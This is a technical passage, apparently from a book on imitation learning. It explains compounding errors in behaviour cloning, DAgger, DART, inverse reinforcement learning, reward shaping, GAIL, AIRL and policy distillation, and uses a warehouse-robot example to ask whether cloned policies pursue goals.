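Even a clone that has learned the right cues sometimes makes a mistake. The mistake can take it somewhere the demonstrator never went, where its training gives it little to go on and further mistakes become more likely. *Distribution shift* is the difference between the situations seen in training and those the policy meets when it acts, and a clone's own mistakes cause some of it. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) recounts that Dean Pomerleau saw ALVINN, the early driving system he built, steer towards the edge of the road and fail to recover.

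Whether a clone recovers from an unfamiliar state depends heavily on what its demonstrators happened to record. Recovery is therefore a weaker test of goal pursuit than it seems, although it resembles the persistence that Nagel described.

### How errors add up

Suppose our robot has to follow a taped line for $T$ steps and loses a point for every step it spends off the line. The operator never leaves the line. The clone makes a wrong move with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step on the line, and once off it can't get back. Step $t$ is then lost if the clone has gone wrong at any of the first $t$ steps, which has probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$. The expected number of lost steps is

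$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right] = T - \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\right)}{\varepsilon}.$$

If the clone gets back immediately, each wrong move costs one step and the expected loss is only $\varepsilon T$.

| Error rate per step | Steps | Steps lost without recovery | Steps lost with immediate recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 37.2 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
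| 0.1% | 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 |

While $\varepsilon T$ is small, the loss without recovery is about $\varepsilon T^2/2$, so doubling the length of the line nearly quadruples it.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a general version in 2010, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, let $C(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a policy, and let $\varepsilon$ be the clone's average error rate in the states the demonstrator visits. The probability that the clone has gone wrong by a given step is at most the sum of its error rates so far, which is at most $T\varepsilon$. Until its first mistake it costs the same as the demonstrator $\pi^*$, and afterwards it costs at most 1 more per step. The extra cost is therefore at most $T\varepsilon$ at each of $T$ steps,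 which gives

$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

There are problems in which the extra cost really does grow this fast.

The bound for a policy that can recover uses a number $u$, the most that one wrong action can cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. Imagine letting the policy drive for one more step before the demonstrator takes over, then one more, until it drives the whole way. Each extension adds at most $u$ times the probability that the two disagree at that step, so

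$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon.$$

On the taped line, $u$ is about 1. In the storeroom, where the robot gets stuck for good, $u$ can be as large as the number of steps left, and the bound is quadratic again.

The $\varepsilon$ in this bound is the error rate in the states the *policy* reaches, whereas cloning keeps errors low only in the states the demonstrator reached. Even if the operator could easily steer back to the tape, the clone must also be able to, and no recording includes an example of this.

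### DAgger and noisy demonstrations

Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples:

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and a policy learns to copy the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task, and a program records the states it reaches.
3. The demonstrator labels each of those states with the action it would have taken there.
4. The program adds the labelled states to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on everything.
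5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developers keep the policy that does best in validation.

If the first policy drifts to the right of the tape, the operator labels those positions "steer left", and the next policy has examples to copy. Developers can let the demonstrator choose some moves in early rounds, so that a poor policy doesn't fill the data with irrelevant states. But Ross and colleagues report that giving the policy full control after the first round often works best.

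They prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the policies has a cost of at most $C(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant. Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best single policy on all the data from $N$ rounds. The proof assumes unlimited data in each round and a strongly convex loss. The bound is also weak for a network too small to copy both the driving and the corrections, because $\varepsilon_N$ would then stay high. In their tests, DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing *Super Mario Bros*.

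The counterfactual teaching that Ortega and colleagues proposed to fix self-delusion has the same structure. Here, though, the learner may already see everything the demonstrator sees and lack only examples.

Laskey and colleagues point out that DAgger is tedious for the people who provide the labels, and that it lets half-trained robots reach dangerous states. Their alternative, DART, adds small random errors to the controls while a person steers, so the person has to show how to correct them. The robot learns from the person's commands, not the added errors.

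The noise should be about as large as the mistakes the trained robot will make. DART trains a policy on a first batch of demonstrations, measures how its commands differ from the person's, and scales the noise to match an estimate of the final robot's error. It then collects another batch with the new noise and retrains the policy on all the data.

On a simulated humanoid, DART's noise lowered the demonstrator's total reward by only 5% during data collection, while DAgger had to run policies that earned 80% less than the demonstrator. When four people trained a real robot to push clutter aside and grasp an object, DART performed 62% better than plain cloning on average. Laskey and colleagues note that noise offers no improvement if the robot has enough data and can copy the demonstrator perfectly. Their analysis also assumes that noise doesn't change how the demonstrator steers, which may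 not hold for people.

Neither method gives the policy any signal about outcomes. A DAgger-trained robot that steers back to the tape is doing what the operator said to do at that spot, so its recovery is consistent with behaviour reproduction.

### When cloning avoids the growth with T

The quadratic bound is stated in terms of the error rate per step. Foster and colleagues instead consider how often a whole trip contains any deviation, and find that cloning with log loss can avoid the growth with $T$ altogether.

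In a simple case, the demonstrator is deterministic and the clone is chosen from a finite list of deterministic policies that includes the demonstrator's own. A candidate that deviates from the demonstrator on a share $\rho$ of trips agrees with all $n$ recorded trips with probability $(1-\rho)^n$, which is 0.6% when $\rho = 5\%$ and $n = 100$. Log loss eliminates any candidate that disagrees with even one recorded action, because its loss is infinite, so any candidate that survives probably deviates on few trips. The share of trips with a deviation is the same whether the demonstrator or the clone is driving, since the two act identically until the first deviation. A deviation reduces a trip's reward by at most $R$, the largest possible total reward.

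Foster and colleagues' guarantee also covers candidates that act at random. If $\Pi$ is the set of candidate policies, the clone's expected return falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 1,000 candidates, $\delta = 0.05$, a reward of 1 for docking and 1,000 recorded trips, the shortfall is at most 0.085, whether a trip has ten steps or ten thousand.

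This doesn't contradict the loss of 37 steps. A clone that errs independently on 1% of steps deviates on 63% of 100-step trips, but it would also fit a large set of recordings badly. Longer trips give a clone more chances to err, but they also provide more recorded steps for ruling out bad candidates.

The result depends on the reward and on whether the agent uses the same policy at every step. The table shows how the guaranteed shortfall grows with $T$ for a fixed number of trips.

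| | Same weights at every step | Separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward has a fixed limit, as with 1 for docking | No growth | Proportional to $T$ |
| Each step can earn up to 1 | Proportional to $T$ | Proportional to $T^2$ |

The guarantee also requires that the network can represent the demonstrator's policy. If it can't, the factor of $T$ may return, depending on how one measures the mismatch. If the demonstrator acts at random, like the operator who sometimes turned the wrong way, the shortfall may shrink only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. In that case, the number of trips needed can grow as $T^2$ when every step can earn reward.

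Foster and colleagues tested the prediction with clones that had the same network design as their demonstrators, so the clones could represent the demonstrators' policies, as required. With rewards rescaled to a fixed total, longer episodes didn't noticeably increase the clones' shortfall on a simulated walking robot or the Atari game *BeamRider*. The shortfall did increase in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer strings need a more complex policy.

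They also prove that for some sets of policies, live corrections, as in DAgger, can't improve on the guarantee, even if mistakes are easy to repair. Corrections do help in other cases. In one construction, the demonstrator's first move is very hard to copy but a wrong first move is simple to repair, so a learner with live corrections only needs to learn the repair.

This theory does not require the clone to recover. The bound treats a trip as worthless after the first deviation, and the clone does well because it rarely deviates. A clone could therefore run for thousands of steps without a fault and still be unable to get back to the tape after leaving it, so a long faultless run is not evidence of persistence.

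### Why continuous actions are harder

A clone that chooses between left and right can match the demonstrator exactly, but a learned steering angle will almost always be slightly off. The clone then deviates at the first step of almost every trip, so it matters whether small deviations grow.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that they can grow exponentially. They illustrate part of the problem with a single number, which we can think of as the robot's distance $x$ from the tape:

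$$x_{t+1} = \xi\rho\, x_t + u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is now the steering correction and $\rho$ is a known number above 1. The sign $\xi$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and the learner doesn't know which. If the operator always stays exactly on the tape, no recording shows what happens to a robot that is slightly off it.

Close to the tape, a smooth clone's correction is roughly proportional to the distance, $u_t = kx_t$. Each step then multiplies the distance by $\rho + k$ if $\xi = 1$ or by $-\rho + k$ if $\xi = -1$, and for any $k$, one of these factors has a size of at least $\rho$. With $\rho = 1.05$, the safest choice is $k = 0$, and an error of one millimetre still grows to 13 centimetres after 100 steps. A clone with $k = -1.05$ corrects perfectly if $\xi = 1$ but more than doubles the distance at every step if $\xi = -1$.

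Their main theorem covers systems that look much safer, in which disturbances die out quickly, both under the demonstrator's control and under no control at all. Doing nothing would keep such a system stable, but it wouldn't imitate the demonstrator. Simchowitz and colleagues construct pairs of systems that the recordings can't tell apart, and prove that any smooth policy that matches the demonstrator in the recorded states destabilises one of the two. The error in use is then at least a constant times

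$$\min\left\{1.05^T\varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\},$$

where $\varepsilon_n$ is the error achievable in the demonstrator's states from $n$ recordings, and $L$ and $M$ limit how sharply the policy can change with the state.

The theorem assumes that the learner doesn't know how the system responds, and that its policy is smooth, has no memory, and adds the same kind of randomness in every state. It makes no assumption about the training method, so it also applies to reinforcement learning from recordings that include rewards. A robot that drifts off and never returns may therefore have been trained on either reward or imitation. If the system is unstable without control, the error can double at every step, whatever kind of policy the learner uses.

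Simchowitz and colleagues also identify ways to avoid exponential error growth. Plain cloning avoids it if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the demonstrator's path, and random noise in the controls can produce that spread, which supports the idea behind DART. *Action chunking*, in which the policy chooses several actions at a time and carries them out without new observations, also avoided exponential error in their simulation. Plain cloning on the same system did worse than random control inputs, and its performance in use worsened during training even as its loss on held-out recordings fell. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies the same two remedies, chunking and more varied data.

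Chunking is a problem for the view that steady performance is a sign of goal pursuit, because it steadies the robot by making it respond less often to the effects of its actions.

The two theories are compatible because Foster and colleagues' guarantee requires the learner to match the demonstrator's actions exactly, which is feasible when choosing from a list of moves but not when setting angles. Rounding angles to a fixed set of values, as Gato does with its 1,024 bins, leaves errors that can also compound. The exponential growth is a worst case, however. Foster and colleagues' walking robot has continuous joint controls, and its clones still performed well on long episodes.

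### A fair recovery test

A cloned agent may recover from unfamiliar states because its training data include recoveries, whether from DAgger, injected noise or an operator's occasional mistakes. It may also recover by luck. Gavenski, Meneguzzi and Rodrigues (2026) point out in *Beyond Mimicry*, a position paper on imitation learning, that an agent that starts somewhere new may reach familiar territory and then rely on memorised behaviour. Its average score would look the same as that of an agent that understood the task.

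An agent with a goal may also fail to recover because it lacks skill. Pearce and Zhu's *Counter-Strike* clone often got stuck in doors and corners when it saw only a short stack of recent frames. Giving the network a memory largely fixed this without changing what the clone was trained to do, so getting stuck was little evidence about its goals.

A fair test therefore needs a disturbance that no demonstrator corrected, a check that the policy can make the necessary moves, and more than one way back. Suppose staff pick up our robot on its way to the dock and put it down in a side room that the operator never entered. The room has two doors, one leading back to the start of the usual corridor and the other opening beside the dock. The robot's map shows both.

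The choice of door distinguishes a policy that returns to a familiar path from one that heads for the dock. A clone that has learned to get back to its usual route, perhaps from noisy demonstrations, would take the corridor door and then drive to the dock as usual. A test that counted only arrivals would score this as a full recovery. A policy with the goal of reaching the dock should take the door beside the dock, and switch to the corridor door if a pallet blocks the shorter way.

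To check competence, we could use a second room of the same shape, where the operator drove out through each door equally often. If the robot gets through those doors 95% of the time but leaves the side room only 30% of the time, poor steering doesn't explain the failure. If it gets through them only 35% of the time, we learn almost nothing about goals from the test. We would also need to check that the robot registers where it is. Gavenski and colleagues suggest a similar way of sorting failures, into failures to recognise objects, plan a sequence and carry out the movements.

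Even a clean pass would leave open whose goal it is, which takes something like the "no entry" sign to settle.

### Altered versions of a robot benchmark

Tests on current robot policies meet some of these requirements. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows written instructions, such as picking up a bottle and putting it in a basket. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks differ from the training tasks only by tiny shifts in where the objects start. They altered the objects, positions, instructions, tasks and surroundings, and ran OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 for 50 episodes per task. All three policies learn from demonstrations and had scored above 90% on the standard version.

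Moving objects or changing what the task required brought success close to zero. In the LIBERO-Goal task suite, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time after objects were moved, while OpenVLA and π0 never did. When Zhou and colleagues moved an object gradually, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely beyond 0.2 of the benchmark's distance units, and π0.5 beyond about 0.4. Gavenski and colleagues propose a similar measure, the *generalisation boundary*, which is the greatest distance from the training conditions at which an agent still reaches a chosen success rate. But a wider boundary needn't mean that an agent has a goal, since training on recordings with more varied positions could also widen it.

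The kinds of mistake are more informative than the zeros. When Zhou and colleagues moved the object, the arm reached for its position in training. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm closed its gripper on the empty space, and when they put a tin of alphabet soup there, it picked up the soup. An agent that wanted the bottle but lacked the skill should have made clumsy attempts at its new position. The arm instead repeated the recorded movement towards the old position, as behaviour reproduction predicts.

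Poor perception is the main alternative explanation, because a policy that can't locate a moved bottle may reach for its usual place. Zhou and colleagues didn't test separately whether the policies could detect the object's new position. Lack of motor skill is a less likely cause, since performance also collapsed on altered tasks built from parts that were in the training data. In one example, the robot could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when a single instruction combined the two.

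Their test with nonsense instructions is weaker evidence. The robot still fetched the salad dressing when the request for it was replaced with "xxx". If the scene alone shows which task is coming, the instruction doesn't help predict the demonstrator's next action, so the cloning loss doesn't train the network to use it. A policy with goals might also reasonably carry out the usual task when the request makes no sense. Zhou and colleagues describe the policies as very sensitive to rephrased instructions in one place and apparently stable in another, which makes the overall effect of wording hard to judge.

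*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) compares each policy's performance after a change with its own performance on unaltered tasks. This partly controls for competence by preventing a generally weak policy from looking fragile. It doesn't show whether a policy could have made the particular movement the altered task needed.

Most of these alterations are made before the robot starts, so they test plasticity more than recovery. A closer test of recovery would wait until the arm has begun to reach, then move the bottle to a spot where the demonstrators had often picked up some other object. The demonstrations would then already include the right movement, and a policy pursuing the bottle would have to choose that movement because of the bottle's new position.

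## Copying behaviour versus inferring the demonstrator's reward

The robot arm that kept reaching for a bottle's old position had learned how its demonstrators moved. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish learning how an expert acts from learning why. Inverse reinforcement learning aims at the second by inferring a reward from the recordings. If our robot inferred that the operator was trying to reach the dock, it could look for another route when the left corridor closes.

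### Many rewards fit the same trips

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Given a policy that somebody followed, and assuming it was the best one for their reward, which rewards could they have had? If the reward depends only on the state, it has to satisfy a simple condition, which Oh's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives. For every state $s$ and every alternative action $a$,

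$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V^\pi(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^\pi(s'),$$

where $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state and $V^\pi(s')$ is the return that the demonstrator's policy earns from there. In words, the operator's move must lead somewhere worth at least as much as any other move does.

Many rewards are consistent with the operator's left turns, including 1 at the dock, 100 at the dock, 1 in the left corridor, and zero everywhere. Ng and Russell choose among them with a rule of thumb, favouring the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible way to pick a reward, but the margin is not evidence that the operator cared about the dock rather than the corridor.

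Watching the operator in another building would help. If the dock there is on the right and the operator turns right, a preference for left corridors no longer explains both sets of trips. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, resolve the ambiguity for a demonstrator who pursues a reward but acts with a known amount of randomness. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) explains more generally why combining behaviour across tasks narrows the set of possible rewards.

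### When the operator makes mistakes

These results assume that the demonstrator is good at getting what they want, or fails in a known way. Our first operator turned right two times in ten. Suppose we assume *noisy rationality*, the model of choice behind maximum entropy goal-directedness, where $U$ is an action's value and a larger $\beta$ means a more careful person. An 80% chance of turning left then requires

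$$\beta\,(U_{\text{left}} - U_{\text{right}}) = \log\frac{0.8}{0.2} = 1.39.$$

The operator might care a lot about docking but be careless, or care only a little but be careful. If misleading signs had made the operator turn right eight times out of ten, the same assumption would imply that the operator preferred the storeroom.

We might hope to infer the carelessness and the reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle it. They describe a person as a pair: a reward $R$, and a *planner* $p$ that turns any reward into a policy and contains all the person's skills and biases. The pair fits if $p(R)$ is the policy we observe. For an operator who always turns left to the dock, all of these pairs fit:

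| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Picks the best route | 1 for docking |
| Picks the worst route | −1 for docking |
| Turns left whatever the reward is | 0 everywhere |
| Takes the largest immediate reward | 1 for whichever move the operator makes |

More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows the operator's policy perfectly in every state. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a pair. Any pair that fits already determines the policy, and a few more instructions turn that policy into the third or fourth row, so those degenerate explanations are close to the shortest possible. The second row needs only two more minus signs than the first. But a realistic account of a person has to describe human biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers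 seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this last step informally, without proving it. They also accept that the result depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the realistic account is very short.

How much this matters depends on how we use the reward. The first two rows predict the same turns in every building, so we can use either to predict the operator. But a robot that plans well would go to the dock if given the first reward, and anywhere else if given the second. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring a usable reward takes *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as sensible behaviour. They think people must share such assumptions, because we often agree about each other's mistakes.

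The same ambiguity arises when we try to infer a clone's goal from its behaviour. The pallet and moved-dock tests assume that a policy with a goal is reasonably good at reaching it, so each test needs a separate check of competence.

### Shaping a reward

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied *reward shaping*, in which designers add hints to a reward so that an agent learns faster. Let $\Phi$ be any function that gives each state a number, called its potential, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

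$$\hat r(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Potential-based reward shaping leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. When we add up the discounted rewards along a route, each later state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting state's potential remains (provided the potential is zero at the end). Every route from the same start therefore loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

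Other bonuses can change which behaviour is optimal. Suppose docking earns 1 and ends the trip, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the designers add 0.3 each time the robot enters the left corridor. Driving straight to the dock from the junction is worth 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2, but driving in and out of the corridor forever is worth 1.58. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that aren't differences in potential. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal behaviour.

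An inferred reward may contain shaping that nobody intended, because a shaped reward and the original fit the recordings equally well. This matters when the building changes. Suppose the left route takes two moves from the junction and the route straight ahead takes three. The potential of each square is the best discounted return available from it, which is 0.9 at the junction. A learner might store the shaped reward as a formula that depends on the square the robot actually reaches, or as a fixed score for each move at each square. The two are identical in the recorded building. The table gives the total discounted reward from the junction before and after a pallet blocks the left corridor.

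| Building | Route | Original reward | Shaped, using the square actually reached | Shaped, stored as a score for each move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | Left | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| As recorded | Straight on | 0.81 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Pallet on the left | Left, pushing forever | 0 | −0.90 | 0 |
| Pallet on the left | Straight on | 0.81 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

With the stored scores, pushing against the pallet is the best policy. Turning left still scores 0 because that score was computed when a left turn led to the corridor. A robot could plan perfectly with this reward and still behave exactly like a clone.

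### GAIL

Inverse reinforcement learning used to be slow, because each candidate reward needed its own round of reinforcement learning. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, avoid recovering a reward at all. Their method, GAIL, trains two networks against each other. The *discriminator* $D(s,a)$ looks at a state and an action and estimates the probability that they came from the learner and not the demonstrator. The training repeats three steps:

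1. The learner acts in the environment, and a program records what it does.
2. The discriminator trains to tell the learner's state–action pairs from the demonstrator's.
3. The learner trains by reinforcement learning with the reward $-\log D(s,a)$, which is high when the discriminator takes its behaviour for the demonstrator's.

This looks like reward training, and the learner really does practise and learn from the results. But the reward measures resemblance. Ho and Ermon describe a policy by its *occupancy measure*,

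$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{t} \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi),$$

which is how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits counting less. They prove that GAIL minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(\rho_\pi, \rho_E) - \lambda H(\pi).$$

The first term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the learner's occupancy is from the demonstrator's $\rho_E$. The second rewards randomness in the policy, with a weight $\lambda$ that was zero in all but one of the paper's tasks.

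Suppose the learner has become better than the operator, who turned left 80% of the time, and now turns left 99% of the time. Considering only the decision at the junction, the best discriminator gives a left turn $D = 0.99/(0.99+0.80) = 0.55$ and a right turn $D = 0.01/(0.01+0.20) = 0.05$. The learner's reward is then 0.59 for turning left and 3.04 for turning right, so training makes it go to the storeroom more often. It settles at turning left 80% of the time, where each turn has a reward of 0.69.

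Ho and Ermon also show that full inverse reinforcement learning can give the same result as copying behaviour. If the method may choose any reward function, with no preference among them, then training a policy on the recovered reward reproduces the demonstrator's occupancy measure exactly. Inferring a reward therefore makes a difference only if something restricts the possible rewards, or if the robot uses the reward somewhere new.

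GAIL has an advantage over cloning because the learner practises in the states its own mistakes lead to. On nine simulated control tasks, with small sets of demonstrations, it nearly always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. On the humanoid task, it matched the demonstrator with every amount of data, while cloning never got above 60%. But cloning needed fewer demonstrations on a simple reaching task, and GAIL needed about as much practice as training the demonstrators on the true reward did.

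Once trained, a GAIL policy is a fixed network like any clone, so when the pallet appears it will probably turn left and push. Further training in the changed building might not change this, depending on when the operator's recordings end. If they stop on arrival at the dock, a robot stuck at the junction is at least doing something the operator did there, while a robot taking the long way round passes through squares the operator never visited. If they include hours of charging, the long way round makes the robot's day look more like the operator's, so training would favour it.

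### AIRL

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a reward that would still work after the environment changed. They kept GAIL's contest between two networks but gave the discriminator a particular form, in which a high value now means that the behaviour looks like the demonstrator's:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

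The function $g$ is the learned reward, and $h$ acts as a potential, so it can absorb the shaping. If the environment is deterministic and the demonstrator's true reward depends only on the state, $g$ converges to that reward plus a constant, and $h$ converges to the best achievable return from each state plus a constant.

Without this split, the best $f$ is the log probability that the demonstrator takes action $a$ in state $s$. A new policy trained on that reward is rewarded for copying the demonstrator. The stored scores in the table have the same problem.

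Restricting $g$ to states makes the reward portable, because $g$ can then reward being at the dock but not turning left. Fu and colleagues prove that a state-only reward that explains the behaviour in one environment gives the right policy in all others, provided the true reward is also state-only and the environment's states are sufficiently connected. They also claim the converse, that only state-only rewards give the right policy in every environment. That seems too strong, since the shaped reward that uses the square actually reached depends on the next state and still ranks the routes correctly after the pallet appears.

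The researchers inferred a reward in one environment, then tested it by training a new policy on it in another. The simplest test used random environments with 16 states and four actions. When the reward depended only on the state, the method recovered the true reward and led to the best possible policy after the researchers changed how actions moved the agent. When the reward also depended on actions, the new policy did only slightly better than acting at random.

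The next test resembles our pallet example. A point had to reach a target in a small maze by going left around a wall. The researchers then moved the wall so that only the right side was open. The state-only version of AIRL was the only method that reached the target consistently. The other methods had learned to take the old path, which was now blocked.

In the last test, the demonstrator was a simulated four-legged robot running forwards. The researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The scores are averages over five runs.

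| Method | Score with the disabled legs |
|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| An earlier adversarial method, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| An earlier adversarial method, state–action reward | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy, moved over without further training | −58.8 |

AIRL's robot turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a movement that no demonstration contained. This is good evidence that the learned reward captured something about the result the demonstrator was getting. But the robot's score was only 41% of what the true reward gave, and part of the gap between AIRL and GAIL comes from practice, because GAIL's policy had no chance to practise with the new legs.

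Restricting AIRL's learned reward to depend only on states lowers its score when the environment is the same in training and testing. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, the state-only version scored 891.9, while the unrestricted version scored 1839.8 and the demonstrator 1811.2. GAIL and unrestricted AIRL performed about equally on the standard tasks, so their scores on an ordinary benchmark wouldn't be enough to tell which of them had learned anything about why the demonstrator acted.

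A state-only reward also doesn't settle which state matters, so the robot could treat reaching a dead dock as success. The recovered reward may leave out things the operator cared about. If the recordings never included a "no entry" sign, the method would have no evidence that driving past one should be penalised, and a robot that replans to "be at the dock" would drive past a sign that would have stopped the operator. Inferring the reward can therefore turn an imitator into an agent that pursues outcomes, including the wrong ones if the inference is mistaken.

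### Inferring intent from one to three demonstrations

Recent methods skip the long retraining by pairing the inference with something that can already plan or reach goals. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, represent an intention as a short Python program that takes a description of a scene and returns goals, an order for them, and constraints. Their system works as follows:

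1. It reconstructs the objects in each demonstration in 3D.
2. A vision–language model, which handles images and text, proposes several programs that might explain what the person did.
3. A planner scores each program by asking how sensible the demonstration would have been if that had been the intention.
4. The model sees the scores and proposes better programs, and the cycle repeats.
5. In a new scene, the planner carries out the best program with whatever movements the scene requires.

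The scoring follows Bayes' rule. For a program $E$ and demonstrations $\tau^{(k)}$ that start from scenes $x_0^{(k)}$,

$$p(E \mid D) \propto p(E)\prod_k p(\tau^{(k)} \mid x_0^{(k)}, E).$$

In one example, the system produced a program from three demonstrations for putting utensils in a pot upright, in order of size, without being given a description of the task. In a new kitchen, the program picks out the utensils and sorts them, and the planner works out the movements.

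On a real robot arm and a set of 2D puzzles, the method raised success by 34 percentage points with one demonstration and 28 with three. The baselines were vision–language models that planned without this scoring, so the figures don't measure the gain over cloning. The method relies on a planner that can already pick up, move and place objects, and it learns no new movements. The $p(E)$ in the formula comes from the vision–language model's estimate of what people usually want. In effect, this estimate supplies the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann said the recordings could not provide.

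Like this system, the goal-inference agent of Wantlin and colleagues has to avoid explanations that fit almost anything. Suppose a demonstration passes through the lobby and ends at the dock, and visiting the right place earns a reward of 1 under either goal. If 90% of possible trips pass through the lobby and 10% reach the dock, the average of $e^R$ over all trips, written $Z_g$ in their formula, is 2.55 for the lobby and 1.17 for the dock. Dividing the demonstration's $e^R$ by $Z_g$ makes the dock 68% likely, whereas ignoring $Z_g$ would leave the two goals at 50% each. Wantlin and colleagues prove that an earlier method without this term can consistently misidentify what the demonstrator was doing. Their agent outperformed earlier methods at imitating from a single demonstration, including on tasks with no particular end state, although it summarises every demonstration as one state to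 reach.

### Whether large clones infer intent

A clone has no separate planner, but its network might learn to do something similar. Suppose the recordings cover thousands of buildings, and each episode shows one operator pursuing the same goal in two of them, one after the other. The first trip shows the goal, and the layout of the second building determines how to reach it. Memorised routes would be useless, so the cloning loss favours inferring the goal and working out a route. The route would still be the one the operator would choose, including any mistakes.

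Gato's training gave much weaker pressure of this kind, because recognising the task from the prompt was often enough. The robot policies that reached for a bottle's old position were under even less pressure to learn anything else. The vision–language models in Zandonati and colleagues' system are better evidence, since they can evidently propose sensible intentions from a few demonstrations. But they did much worse at the tasks without the planner's scores, and such models usually get further training after pretraining, so we can't attribute this ability to copying alone.

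One test would separate intent inference from copying fairly cleanly. We prompt a clone with a recording in which the operator takes the long way round to the dock. The operator's movements are identical in two versions of the recording, but a pallet blocks the short route in only one of them. We then put the robot in a new building where a short route and a long route are both open.

A policy that copies movements should take the long route after both prompts. A policy that infers intent should take the short route after the first prompt, because the pallet explains the operator's detour. After the second, it should be more likely to take the long route, because the operator passed up an easier route and presumably had a reason. The training recordings must not pair blocked corridors in one trip with short routes in the next, or a cloned policy could pass the test by learning that association.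 We would also need to know that the policy can detect the pallet in the prompt and drive both routes when asked.

Gavenski and colleagues suggest varying one thing at a time in such tests, such as the colour, number or order of the blocks, while keeping the basic movements the same. For the detour test, we could replace the pallet with a wet floor, a crowd or a locked door. A clone that has only learned about pallets would treat a detour round a wet floor as a preference for the long route.

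## Clones of agents that were trained by reward

The operator in our examples is a person, but a demonstrator can also be a program that learned from rewards, as most of Gato's demonstrators did. Rewards shaped those programs' recorded actions, although Gato itself never received a reward. A clone of a reward-trained agent might therefore pick up that agent's goals by copying its actions.

Researchers call the copied network the *teacher* and the copy the *student*. A student could inherit four things:

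- skill in situations like the recorded ones
- the teacher's internal representation of its goal
- the teacher's way of adapting when outcomes change
- any mistaken goal that the teacher picked up in training

A high score on familiar tasks is evidence only of the skill.

### Policy distillation

Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Distillation*, trained student networks to play Atari games by copying a DQN, a network that estimates the return from each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. They recorded each screen with the DQN's estimates as it played, then trained the students on these records without any reward.

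They tried three training targets. The student could predict the DQN's chosen action with log loss, which is ordinary cloning. It could predict all the estimates $Q(a)$, with a penalty for squared error. Or it could match a set of probabilities made from the estimates,

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(a')/\tau}},$$

by minimising the KL divergence. The number $\tau$ is the temperature.

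Suppose a teacher at our junction estimates 0.90 for left, 0.81 for straight on and 0 for right. The recorded action is just "left". At $\tau = 0.1$, the probabilities are 71%, 29% and almost zero, so the student can also learn that going straight on is a good second choice. At $\tau = 0.01$, left gets 99.99% and this information is nearly gone. Rusu and colleagues found that 0.01 worked best, so their students learned about alternatives mainly where the teacher rated two actions almost equally.

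The table gives each student's score as a percentage of its teacher's.

| Game | Chosen action | All estimates | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 77.6 | 33.9 | 94.7 |
| *Freeway* | 101.4 | 99.4 | 103.5 |
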